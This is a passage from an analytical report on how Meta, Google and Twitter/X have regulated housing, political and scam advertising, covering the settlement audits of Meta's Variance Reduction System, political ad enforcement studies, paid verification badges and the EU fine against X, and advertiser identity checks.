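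Besides checking the arithmetic, the firm ran invented users and ads through its own version of the calculation and compared the output with Meta's. The main discrepancy came from random noise that Meta adds to its estimates of race to prevent individuals from being identified. The share of invented ads with a variance of 5% or less was 54.2% without the noise and averaged 32.9% with it. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data. On average the noise made Meta's results look worse, so it probably did not help the company pass, but it makes the figure for any single ad unreliable.

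Guidehouse again verified Meta's compliance for the last four months of 2023, when the final targets fell due, and, in a later report, for May to August 2024. Imana and colleagues point out that the firm had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs. The settlement did let the reviewer request more information, with the court as the last resort if Meta refused. Even so, this was co-regulation with weak independent checking, because Meta selected the evidence.

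The settlement also covered housing ads that the system misses because nobody labels them as housing ads. Every four months, Meta had to report how many false positives and false negatives it had found in a sample. Platforms rarely have to count the ads they miss, but the agreement set no limit on how many Meta could miss.

### An outside test of the new system

Imana and colleagues ran the first test that did not depend on Meta's data. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched on the Variance Reduction System, and once without the label. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours to an audience drawn from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women,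 white men and white women. They tested six ads for two attributes and repeated each test three times, which gave 36 pairs of ads to compare.

The system did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 of the relevant pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5% for 15 of 18 ads. The change in who saw the ads is harder to dispute than the exact percentages, which are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from ads that the system had adjusted. That estimate assumes that the system was working.

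But the adjusted ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it than before, including the group the system was supposed to help, an outcome fairness researchers call levelling down.

Imana and colleagues traced the problem partly to the terms of the settlement, and made three criticisms:

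- The settlement counts impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by sex is zero.
- Every ad above the minimum size counts equally towards coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could leave the largest ads uncorrected and still meet its targets.
- Nothing in the targets prevents levelling down, because Meta can close a gap by showing the ad less to the favoured group.

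The researchers quantified the second criticism using about 33,000 political ads from Meta's Ad Library. The 81% target for race allows Meta to miss the limit on 19% of ads, and the largest 19% of ads in the sample accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. The researchers assumed that housing ads vary in size in a similar way, and they had no evidence that Meta had exempted large ads. The reviewer could have checked for this by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed.

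The researchers also tried dividing the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person, so fairer delivery did not require the system's extra cost. But the method would be awkward for Meta to adopt. Its rules stop housing advertisers from choosing an audience by sex, so Meta would have to split the budget for them, which would mean sorting individual users by estimated race. The researchers did not need estimates because they had voter records. They offered the method only as proof that something better was possible.

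*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a plain-language guide to the same research, adds that the system corrects for race and sex but not for disability or national origin, which the Fair Housing Act also covers. The system also doesn't correct for combinations of attributes, so an ad could reach the right share of women and the right share of Black users but hardly any Black women.

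### What Meta volunteered, and the end of court oversight

Litigation forced the largest changes, but Meta extended several of them further than it had to.

| Change | Took effect | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting limits on US housing, job and credit ads | December 2019 | Civil rights groups' lawsuit |
| Same limits in Canada, then Europe | December 2020 and December 2021 | Meta's choice |
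| Removal of sensitive interests from all ads | 2022 | Meta's choice |
| Variance Reduction System for US housing ads | January 2023 | Justice Department lawsuit |
| Same system for US job and credit ads | October 2023 | Meta's choice |
| US limits widened from credit to other financial products | January 2025 | Meta's choice |

Meta's choices were partly tied to the lawsuits. Its settlement with the Justice Department required it to build the system for housing ads, and it announced the extension to job and credit ads when it settled. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's own account, presents the extension as part of a broader commitment to civil rights.

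Imana and colleagues compared the voluntary version of the correction with the compulsory one by running the hair product ad under each label, to the same kind of balanced audience. With no label, the ad went to an audience that was 60% to 65% Black, against a baseline of 42%. The housing label lowered that share to 43% to 44%. The job and credit labels lowered it only to 55% to 60%, which left the variance above the 10% limit for housing ads. The test covered one ad, run three times under each label, and Meta had never published targets for job and credit ads, so these results did not breach a published target. But the correction was much weaker where no court could enforce it, even though the company, the ad and the underlying technology were the same.

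The court's authority over housing ads was also temporary. Under the settlement, it was due to end on 27 June 2026 unless the parties jointly sought a change. It is unclear whether they did, or whether Meta still runs the Variance Reduction System. The Justice Department's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations was due to expire the same day, but the Fair Housing Act has no end date.

As of 9 July 2026, Meta still required advertisers of housing, jobs and financial services to label their ads and accept restricted targeting, according to ConductAtlas, a site that monitors company policies. Any advertiser would notice if Meta dropped those limits, because the missing targeting options would return to the menu. Neither advertisers nor users would see a change to the bidding software, but outsiders could still detect one by repeating the paired test, which needs only an ordinary advertiser's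 account, public voter records and $20 an ad.

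## 2019 to 2024: three different rules for political ads, and how they were enforced

By 2019 Facebook, Google and Twitter all ran some checks on political advertisers and published at least some of their ads. That autumn the companies adopted three different policies on whether to sell political ads at all, how precisely campaigns could target them, and what to do when a politician's ad was false.

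### A ban, a limit and an exemption

Facebook used outside fact-checkers to review suspect posts and ads, but it exempted politicians. In *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (2019), Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who had become Facebook's head of global affairs, argued that voters should judge politicians' claims for themselves and that a private company should not be a "self-appointed referee". The exemption let politicians run ads that made new false claims, but Facebook said it would reject an ad that reused a photo, video or link its fact-checkers had already debunked. Politicians' ads also had to follow Facebook's rules against hate speech and voter intimidation.

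Facebook also kept detailed targeting. Leathern (2020) wrote in *Expanded Transparency and More Controls for Political Ads* that charities and both main US parties had told the company the tools were important for reaching key audiences. He added that presidential candidates put over 85% of their Facebook spending into campaigns aimed at more than 250,000 people. This figure offers limited reassurance, because it leaves out every other political advertiser and 250,000 people is only about one American in 1,300. Facebook promised users a setting that would show them fewer political ads, rather than restricting advertisers.

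Leathern argued that private companies should not make such decisions, and endorsed the Honest Ads Act. But that bill dealt with disclosure, so Facebook would still have had to decide whether to check politicians' claims or limit targeting.

Twitter banned political ads worldwide. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced the decision on 30 October 2019 in a series of tweets, which Democracy in Action's *Twitter to Stop Political Advertising* (2019) reproduces. He wrote that political reach "should be earned, not bought". He argued that a message earns reach when people choose to follow an account or retweet it, and that paying for reach takes that choice away from them.

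The ban cost Twitter little. *Twitter tightens bans on political ads and causes* (Dang and Dave, 2019) reports that political ads for the 2018 midterm elections brought in less than $3 million, and that the company did not expect to change its revenue forecast. Facebook's archive, by comparison, recorded more than $620 million of political ads in its first year. Eric Wilson, a political strategist, told Dang and Dave that similar bans at Facebook and Google would be "catastrophic" for little-known candidates in local races, who depend on cheap ads to introduce themselves.

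Google's *An update on our political ads policy*, published in November 2019, took a middle course. Election advertisers could choose their audience only by age, gender and location, down to the postal code. They could still pick the subject of the page or video where an ad appeared, such as a story about the economy. American campaigns could no longer target people using public voter records or general political leaning. Google wanted more people to see and discuss the same ads, as they do with television, radio and print ads. It began enforcing the limit in Britain within a week, before a general election, and extended it to most of the world on 6 January 2020.

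Postal codes still let advertisers target voters fairly precisely, and they can be a proxy for a voter's politics, much as they had been for race in housing ads. Google also differed from Facebook by applying its ban on false claims to politicians as well as to other advertisers, although it expected to act on very few political ads because "no one can sensibly adjudicate every political claim".

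### What is an issue ad?

Twitter's ban required its staff to distinguish political ads from other ads. The final rules, published two weeks after Dorsey's announcement, banned any ad that referred to a candidate, party, official, election, law, regulation or court ruling. They also barred certain American organisations from advertising at all, including political action committees and 501(c)(4) groups, which are nonprofits that mainly campaign on policy. Other advertisers could raise awareness of a social cause if they did not call for political or legislative change.

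Mooney, in *Twitter to Hit Muffle on Advocacy Ads and 501(c)(4)s*, compared two ads that had appeared on Twitter before the ban. ExxonMobil had paid for 271,000 impressions of a video disputing news reports that the company had known for decades how its products affected the climate. The Environmental Defense Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) group, had promoted a newspaper article by a Florida state legislator about how climate change would affect the south of the state. Mooney, who wrote for an advocacy group that opposed the ban, concluded that ExxonMobil could probably run its ad again because it criticized news reports rather than a law, but that the environmental group could not because it was a 501(c)(4).

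Both ads were meant to influence the same public argument. A test based on an ad's content would have required Twitter's reviewers to decide whether a company defending its reputation was also lobbying. A test based on the type of organisation is much easier to apply, but it let only one side of the argument advertise.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, had made the same objection on 5 November, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren, Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey spar over political ad ban*. Dorsey indicated in response that there would be exceptions, BuzzFeed News' *Here's The Major Exception To Twitter's Political Ad Ban* reported. So Twitter narrowed its rule before it took effect on 22 November, but not enough to allow the environmental group's ads. Del Harvey, the executive in charge of the policy, admitted that "some areas will be more subjective", according to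 AdExchanger's *Twitter Unveils Its Political Ad Ban Policy*.

Google avoided most of the problem by regulating only ads that featured candidates, officeholders, parties or ballot measures. Its limit did not cover a general ad about climate change, whoever paid for it.

Facebook adopted the widest definition. As of November 2026, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* still covers ads about "any social issue" in the places where they run, as well as ads by or about politicians. Facebook later exempted ads that mainly sell a product. In the company's own examples, reported by Social Media Today, an ad for tickets to a show about tackling climate change does not count as an issue ad, but an ad for leather patches embroidered with "Support refugees" does. Ads can easily fall outside this exemption. Femia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights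 group, reports that Meta removed an ad for a course that trains people to support women through abortions, even though it was selling a service.

### Counting what Facebook missed

The data feed from Edelson and her colleagues' first study left out the political ads that Facebook missed. Le Pochat and colleagues, a team that included Edelson, worked around this by using the Ad Library's website, which listed every ad a page was currently running, political or not. Nonpolitical ads disappeared from the site when they ended, so the researchers had to copy them while they were live.

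They tracked every page that had recently run a political ad and tried to copy its listings once a day from 9 July 2020 to 9 February 2021. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers, including 4.2 million political ads. Fourteen days after first seeing an ad, they checked whether Facebook had flagged it as political.

The researchers identified missed ads by advertiser rather than content, because Facebook's policy treats every ad by a candidate, party or other political figure as political. They looked for pages that clearly belonged to such advertisers. Some pages matched official registers, such as Brazil's list of candidates, and others had described themselves to Facebook as a "Politician" or "Political Organization". In a random sample of 50 American pages from the self-described group, all were genuine. The researchers counted an ad from any of these pages as missed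 if neither the advertiser nor Facebook had marked it as political, and they found 116,963 such ads.

Facebook had detected 72,678 undeclared ads after they began running, but many of these detections were mistakes. Three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 detected ads from American advertisers and judged that 166 (55%) were not political under Facebook's definition. Many were ordinary commercial ads. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas that invited people to look at its new models and "competitive pricing".

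Applying the American error rate to all 72,678 detected ads gives an estimate of 40,191 wrong detections and 32,487 right ones.

| Undeclared ads | Facebook flagged | Facebook did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | Not counted |

The audit's two headline results follow from these numbers. Facebook missed 116,963 ads and detected 72,678, so it missed 61% more than it detected. Adding the 40,191 ads it wrongly flagged to those it missed gives 157,154 errors, which is 83% of the 189,641 ads in the table.

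The 83% leaves out the millions of car, shoe and pizza ads that Facebook correctly left alone, so it does not mean that Facebook misjudged most ads. The researchers did not know how many ads Facebook carried in total, so they could not fill in the "Not counted" cell and chose measures that do not depend on it.

Some of the audit's other choices favoured Facebook. The researchers could not agree on 69 of the 300 sampled ads, and their estimate counts all 69 as correct detections. They also counted missed ads only from openly political pages, although undeclared issue ads from companies or charities are probably harder to spot.

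A bigger uncertainty is that the audit could not include ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, so it measured only how well Facebook dealt with ads that got past this first check. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States in the eight months before the 2020 election because the advertiser had not completed authorisation. The same ad could count several times if the advertiser kept resubmitting it, but the first check clearly caught a lot.

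Facebook typically took less than two days to detect an undeclared ad, but half of all political ads ran for less than three days. It caught another 49,263 ads only after they had stopped running. Penalties were as weak as those Edelson's earlier study had found. The 75 pages with the most detected ads all kept advertising. Only 22 of them began declaring a larger share of their ads, and 12 of those did so only briefly.

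However, advertisers themselves had become better at declaring their political ads. The share that ran undeclared until Facebook caught them fell from about a tenth in the archive's first year to 1.7% in the new data.

### Facebook's reply, and the gap between countries

A Meta spokesperson replied that the audit had found possible problems with under 5% of political ads, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021). This is correct, since the 157,154 errors equal less than 4% of the political ads in the data. But Meta's figure counts as successes about four million ads that advertisers had declared themselves, which Meta did not have to detect.

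A different calculation from the same data comes closer to showing how often Facebook catches political ads that advertisers don't declare. Openly political pages ran 122,973 undeclared ads, and Facebook detected 6,010 of them, or 4.9%. These should have been the easiest to catch, because many of the pages had told Facebook that they belonged to politicians.

The results also differed greatly between countries. In the United States, Facebook missed 0.85% of the ads run by self-described political pages. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* puts the miss rate at 45% in Malaysia, 37% in North Macedonia and 34% in Argentina.

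These percentages include ads that advertisers declared, so they partly measure the advertisers' honesty. Openly political pages in the United States left 11,356 ads undeclared, and Facebook detected 416 of them, or 3.7%, a lower rate than it managed worldwide. American voters saw fewer unlabelled ads mainly because American campaigns labelled their own. Facebook may deserve some credit for this, because stricter checks before ads ran could have led campaigns to declare them.

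Edelson thought Facebook had invested more in the United States. She told Michigan Public that the company seemed to search American ads for political keywords, which requires someone to learn a country's politics and compile a list of terms. This would also explain some of the false positives, which included ads that mentioned vaccines or showed a person in a mask, and one ad from a shop called "Mayors". A local group could have lost an ad for a vaccination drive. Le Pochat and colleagues were more cautious about what caused the differences between countries, since only some countries held elections during the study.

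### A second audit, in Europe

European researchers later measured how well Meta detected political ads. They did not have to collect the ads before they disappeared, because EU law has required large platforms to keep a public archive of all their ads since August 2023. In *No Embargo In Sight*, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024) used Meta's archive to study 30 million ads that began running in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024. They labelled more than 3,000 ads by hand in 14 languages, trained a language model on them, and used it to identify ads that met Meta's definition of political.

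They estimated that Meta acted on less than 5% of undeclared political ads. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) later estimated 7.7% for the same number of countries. It also found that over 60% of the ads Meta treated as political fell outside its guidelines, close to the 55% that Le Pochat's team had found in the United States.

The 7.7% figure depends on how accurately software recognises political ads, and small errors matter when most ads are commercial. If a model wrongly classed just 1% of 30 million ads as political, it would add 300,000 supposed misses and make Meta's enforcement look much worse than it was. But a simpler test also suggests that enforcement was weak. Bouchaud and colleagues found 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron, and Meta had acted on only 16.3% of them, although a search for his name would have found them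 all.

The European data also give firmer evidence of a language gap. Meta acted on 22.8% of undeclared political ads in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, but 3.9% in Hungary. Unlike the miss rates for Malaysia and the United States, these figures exclude declared ads, so advertisers in Ireland declaring their ads more often would not explain the difference.

On 30 April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on suspicion that it was moderating ads too weakly, particularly political ones, according to Agence Europe's *EU opens formal proceedings against Meta*. Bouchaud and colleagues nonetheless considered Meta's ad archive more complete than those of X, Snapchat and Bing, whose enforcement they could not examine in the same way.

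### Pausing political ads around elections

Facebook applied a stricter rule around the 2020 American election. It refused new political ads in the week before the vote on 3 November, then stopped all political ads in the United States from 4 November until 4 March 2021.

Many advertisers kept running political ads during the pause. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. The researchers inferred from the pages' history that these ads were political, so some may not have been, but others clearly were. One advertiser was a sitting senator and former presidential candidate who had spent almost $10 million on ads. Five of the 75 pages with the most detected ads had declared nearly all their ads before the election and none afterwards. Facebook took down only 3% of the ads those five pages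 ran during the pause.

The pause relied on advertisers to declare which of their ads were political. Honest campaigns stopped advertising, but a dishonest one could continue by leaving out the declaration. Undeclared ads that ran carried no "Paid for by" line and disappeared from the Ad Library when they ended, so for these advertisers the stricter rule produced less transparency than the ordinary one.

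Meta scheduled another pause before the 2026 midterms, from 27 October to election day on 3 November. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*, reported that no new political ads could start in that period, but ads already shown to at least one person could continue. Advertisers could change the budget for these ads or switch them on and off, but could not change their content or targeting.

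This rule was milder than the one in 2020, which had continued for four months after the vote. Campaigns also had an obvious workaround: they could run a dozen ads briefly in mid-October, switch them off, and spend their money on whichever one suited the final week. The pause would still prevent a campaign from running a new ad in response to a last-minute event, including an opponent's false claim.

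### Who can check, and how long a rule lasts

In August 2021, after Le Pochat's team had finished collecting data but before it published the results, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson and other New York University researchers, which also cut off their access to its ad data. The dispute was over a separate project called Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to share which ads they saw and how advertisers had targeted them.

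Facebook called this unauthorised scraping (automated copying of data from its site) and argued it put users' privacy at risk. It also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency replied that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

Privacy is a reasonable concern when software reads people's Facebook pages, even with the volunteers' consent. But the closure also showed that a company could cut off the people who had most thoroughly documented its errors. The audit of missed ads was also vulnerable, because Le Pochat and colleagues acknowledged that Facebook's terms might prohibit the copying their study depended on. They argued that the public interest justified it.

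Le Pochat and Edelson later wrote in an article republished by CEPA, a think tank, that Facebook's disclosure policies were good but "only meaningful if they are enforced". They wanted the law to guarantee data access for journalists and campaign groups as well as academics. The European archive partly met this goal, and it let Bouchaud's team repeat the central measurement without the risk that Meta would object to their method.

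Company rules on political ads have also varied in how long they last. Facebook's requirement that political advertisers prove their identity and disclose who paid has applied in the United States since 2018, although Meta no longer accepts political ads in the EU. Twitter's ban did not last nearly as long. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in January 2023 it relaxed its restrictions on US ads about social causes. That August, the company, now called X, resumed accepting ads from American candidates and parties.

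Dorsey had presented the ban as a matter of principle, and his argument about paying for political reach applied as well in 2023 as in 2019. But the rule had no legal force, and the new owner could drop it without asking a regulator or the users it was supposed to protect. The ban had covered the 2020 presidential election and the 2022 midterms, but candidates could buy ads on the platform again more than a year before the 2024 presidential election.

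## 2022 to 2026: paid badges and identity checks on advertisers

Beginning in 2009, Twitter put a blue badge beside the names of well-known people and organisations once its staff had confirmed who ran the accounts. On 9 November 2022, less than two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the badge to anyone who would pay $7.99 a month.

Twitter called both kinds of account "verified", and platforms also use that word for advertisers whose identity they have checked. A reader can draw different conclusions from each check.

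| Check | What the company confirms | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Badge for notable accounts | The account belongs to the well-known person or organisation it names | A post under Eli Lilly's name comes from Eli Lilly |
| Paid badge | Someone has paid for a subscription | Someone thinks the account is worth $7.99 a month |
| Advertiser identity check | The legal name of the person or company behind an ad | Who is answerable if the ad is a fraud |

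These checks do not verify that a post is true or that an ad is honest. Scammers can pass an identity check under their own names, but doing so gives the police a lead and makes it hard for them to sign up again after a ban.

### The fake Eli Lilly

On 10 November 2022, the day after the paid badge went on sale, an account with a blue badge posed as the insulin maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Eli Lilly apologised from its real account for the misleading message.

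Eli Lilly's impersonator had really paid, so Twitter's new payment check worked as designed. But readers saw a badge that Twitter had used for 13 years to confirm people's names. Under the old system, Twitter's staff could have contacted Eli Lilly before granting the badge. A passport check would have told Twitter who the impersonator was, but it would have protected readers only if someone had also compared the passport with the account name. Facebook had left the same gap in 2018, when it checked reporters' documents and then approved ads they submitted in Mike Pence's name.

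Other impersonators posed as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the games company Valve, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a ruling against Twitter. Twitter stopped selling the badge on 11 November, after two days. Before the launch, its staff had warned of impersonation and confusion in a long document that the decision-makers largely ignored. The company later told the Commission that the document concerned an early test version.

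Sales resumed on 12 December with new conditions. A subscriber needed a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old, with no recent changes to its profile, so an impersonator could no longer open an account and buy a badge the same day. Companies could get a gold badge and governments a grey one.

These changes dealt with the crudest impersonations, but the blue badge still did not confirm anyone's identity. From April 2023 Twitter began removing it from notable accounts that did not pay, so a real organisation could look less authentic than an impostor. Staff reviewed applications, but the Commission estimated from the company's figures that they spent no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each. The company, by then called X, later added an optional check of identity documents. Accounts that passed were labelled "ID verified" instead of "verified" but had the same blue tick.

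Charging for the badge did make running thousands of fake accounts more expensive. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that this could deter some spammers, but that $8 was trivial for a government trying to influence an election.

Subscribers also got higher placement in search results and replies. Twitter refused ads from American candidates until August 2023, but from December 2022 a candidate could buy extra reach with a subscription, and readers would see no label disclosing the payment. France's campaign finance regulator considered this a form of undisclosed advertising and announced in July 2023 that candidates could not use the boost in the six months before an election.

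### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* breaks the total down into €45 million for the badge, €40 million for restricting researchers' access to data and €35 million for the ad repository, X's version of an ad library. The Commission did not publish its decision, but Republicans on a US House committee released it in January 2026, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

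The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to verify their users, as the Polish regulator noted in UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). X broke the act by giving readers the impression that it had verified badge holders. It could presumably have sold the same subscription legally with a badge marked "subscriber". The Commission relied partly on a 2023 survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed that the badge still required proof of identity. The explanation of the badge was three clicks away from a user's timeline.

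X objected that the law was unclear, that users generally knew what the badge now meant, and that the survey was weak evidence. The survey was early, and more people may have learned about the change by 2025. But X had done no research of its own on how users understood the badge, and it had acknowledged in a 2023 risk assessment that some users might mistake it for proof of identity.

The other two findings concerned independent checking. To search X's ad repository, a user had to pick one country, one advertiser and a period, so nobody could search by an ad's content or discover an unknown advertiser. Every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive because X's tool checked for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. In a study of French users, the repository contained only 58% of the ads they had seen. X approved none of the applications from researchers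 who wanted data on posts before 26 January 2024, and it had rejected 95.8% of them by that May.

X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the American government applied to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The government objected that the Commission had held Musk personally liable and had involved companies of his that had nothing to do with X. This objection concerns who is liable for the badge and does not address whether the badge misled anyone. The Commission replied that it had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the fine in court, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

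Twitter responded to the impersonators in two days, but that response never corrected the misleading label. The fine came more than three years after the badge first went on sale, partly because the act did not apply to X until August 2023.

### Scam ads on Meta's platforms

Facebook had checked the identity of political advertisers in the United States since 2018. Rob Leathern, who oversaw that work, told Reuters (2025) that he had expected the company to do more verification after he left in 2020. Most other advertisers still needed only a user account. Anyone could open one with an email address or phone number and an unchecked name and birthdate, so a fraudster whom Meta had banned could open another.

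In late 2025 Reuters published a series of articles based on internal Meta documents. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces several of the articles. Meta had projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. A narrower estimate was about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud. Users saw about 15 billion of these ads every day.

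Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. If the software gave 100 advertisers a 90% chance each, and its estimates were accurate, 90 of them would be fraudsters and all 100 could keep advertising. The threshold protected the ten honest businesses but left people exposed to fraud by the other 90. Meta charged suspected fraudsters more in its ad auctions, which reduced the number of scam ads but earned the company more from each one it sold.

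In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost by blocking honest advertisers by mistake.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10% projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give the corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That fall may well mean there were fewer scams, but users might also have been discouraged from reporting anything. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

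### Taiwan requires checks

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify financial advertisers. The following year, Taiwan's regulators were unhappy with Meta's response and extended the requirement to all advertisers. Meta's staff understood that the company would face a $180,000 fine for every unverified scam ad, and calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan. Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

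Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads had since fallen by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. The drop can't be attributed to identity checks alone, because Taiwan had also built software to scan Meta's ads and a website where citizens could report them. Meta's own tests, which come closer to isolating the effect of the checks, found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it.

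Some of this improvement came from ads shifting to other countries. When an advertiser who had chosen several countries could no longer reach Taiwan, Meta's software showed the ad more often in the others. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, and its staff wrote that the harm moved to those countries too. A worldwide requirement would prevent this shift, but it would also stop Meta from recovering the revenue.

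Fraudsters can also advertise under someone else's identity. In November 2025 a Reuters reporter created an ad promising returns of 10% a week. According to the Taipei Times (2025), he could not select Taiwan or Singapore because both required verification. Elsewhere he ran the ad through accounts controlled by advertising agencies. Each account cost him $30 or less to set up, and more than 20,000 people saw the ad. Checking the agency that owns such an account does not reveal who is paying for the ads.

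### Would a company adopt a check that costs it money?

According to the documents, Meta could have introduced verification for all advertisers in any country within six weeks. Its staff estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could eventually cut total revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, a 4.8% cut would be about $7.9 billion a year. Meta expected at most $1 billion in fines over scam ads, so it had little financial reason to verify every advertiser unless a government required it.

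Meta considered verifying all advertisers voluntarily. Its policy staff planned to announce this in the first half of 2025, then postponed the announcement and later cancelled it, for reasons not stated in the documents. The staff described the company's position as "reactive only", meaning it would accept universal checks only where lawmakers required them. Stone denied that this was company policy.

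Meta's record in China also suggests that revenue mattered. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads' share of Chinese ad revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, but Meta shelved other measures that had worked in tests. In May 2025, when staff discussed punishing large Chinese agencies, one employee wrote that "the revenue impact is too high".

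In Japan, Meta found a cheaper way to satisfy regulators. Japanese officials were searching its Ad Library for scams, so staff ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads they found. Staff described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Stone replied that this removed the ads from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. That is a real benefit, but the deletions also made those searches a poor guide to how many scam ads remained. The Ad Library had let outsiders expose Facebook's failings with political ads, and Meta was now using it to make its enforcement look better. Japan did not impose the checks that Meta had feared.

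Google is the main counterexample. It announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had checked more than 90% of them. Some governments required such checks, but Google had committed to them worldwide. Meta's staff reviewed fraudsters' online discussions in April 2025 and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Yet Google and Meta both signed a voluntary anti-scam charter in Hong Kong, where regulators dropped a rule that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Google said it had signed of its own accord.

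Companies can therefore adopt a costly check without a law, as Google did. Its largest rival, Meta, decided against universal checks, even though Meta's staff had noticed that Google was changing what regulators expected.

### Pressure on Meta in 2026

In 2022, Meta promised to accept financial ads in Britain only from firms authorised by the country's financial regulator. But the regulator found 1,052 ads from unauthorised advertisers in one week of November 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain*. The regulator had already warned Meta about the advertisers behind 56% of those ads. British law would not allow fines for paid scam ads until at least 2027.

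Reuters also tried to run the same suspicious investment ad in Britain and Australia, without declaring that it was a financial ad. Meta approved it in Britain. In Australia, where Meta could be fined up to A$50 million, it blocked the ad and asked for proof of authorisation. The test covered only one ad, but it shows that Meta had a working check that it was not applying in Britain.

In March 2026 Meta set a target of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%, according to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams*. The rest would come from businesses it considered low-risk. This would be a large change for Meta, which had cancelled a similar plan a year earlier. But the new target came after Reuters' articles, calls by two US senators for an investigation, and a lawsuit by the US Virgin Islands.

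Meta's target is a share of revenue and Google's 90% is a share of advertisers, so the two are not comparable. If ten large brands spend $90 in total and 90 small shops spend $10 in total, Meta could reach 90% of revenue by checking only the ten brands. The policy's effectiveness would then depend heavily on how well Meta judged which of the 90 shops were low-risk.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam ads. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) names advertiser verification as one possible remedy. Stone replied, "We flat out reject this" (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). He said Meta had taken down over 159 million scam ads during 2025, 92% of them before any user complained. That percentage covers only the ads Meta removed,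 so it doesn't show how many scam ads the company missed.

If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Meta's staff thought universal verification might cost almost exactly that much in its first year if the company lost the full 4.8% of revenue.

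## 2020 to 2026: platform rules for AI-made political content

An identity check can establish who paid for an ad, but not whether the politician in it really said the words. Platforms address this with rules on manipulated media, some of which apply to ordinary posts as well as ads. Facebook adopted such a rule in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

### A rule against one kind of fake

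Under its rule, Facebook would remove a video only if it met both conditions reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020). The video had to be likely to mislead an average person into thinking that someone "said words that they did not actually say", and it had to be made with AI that merged, replaced or superimposed content. Parody and satire were exempt.

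The rule did not cover a slightly altered 2019 video that made Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seem drunk, even though it was one of the videos that had made Facebook consider the subject. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook had left the video up despite complaints, and that it was not technically a deepfake because its maker had not used AI.

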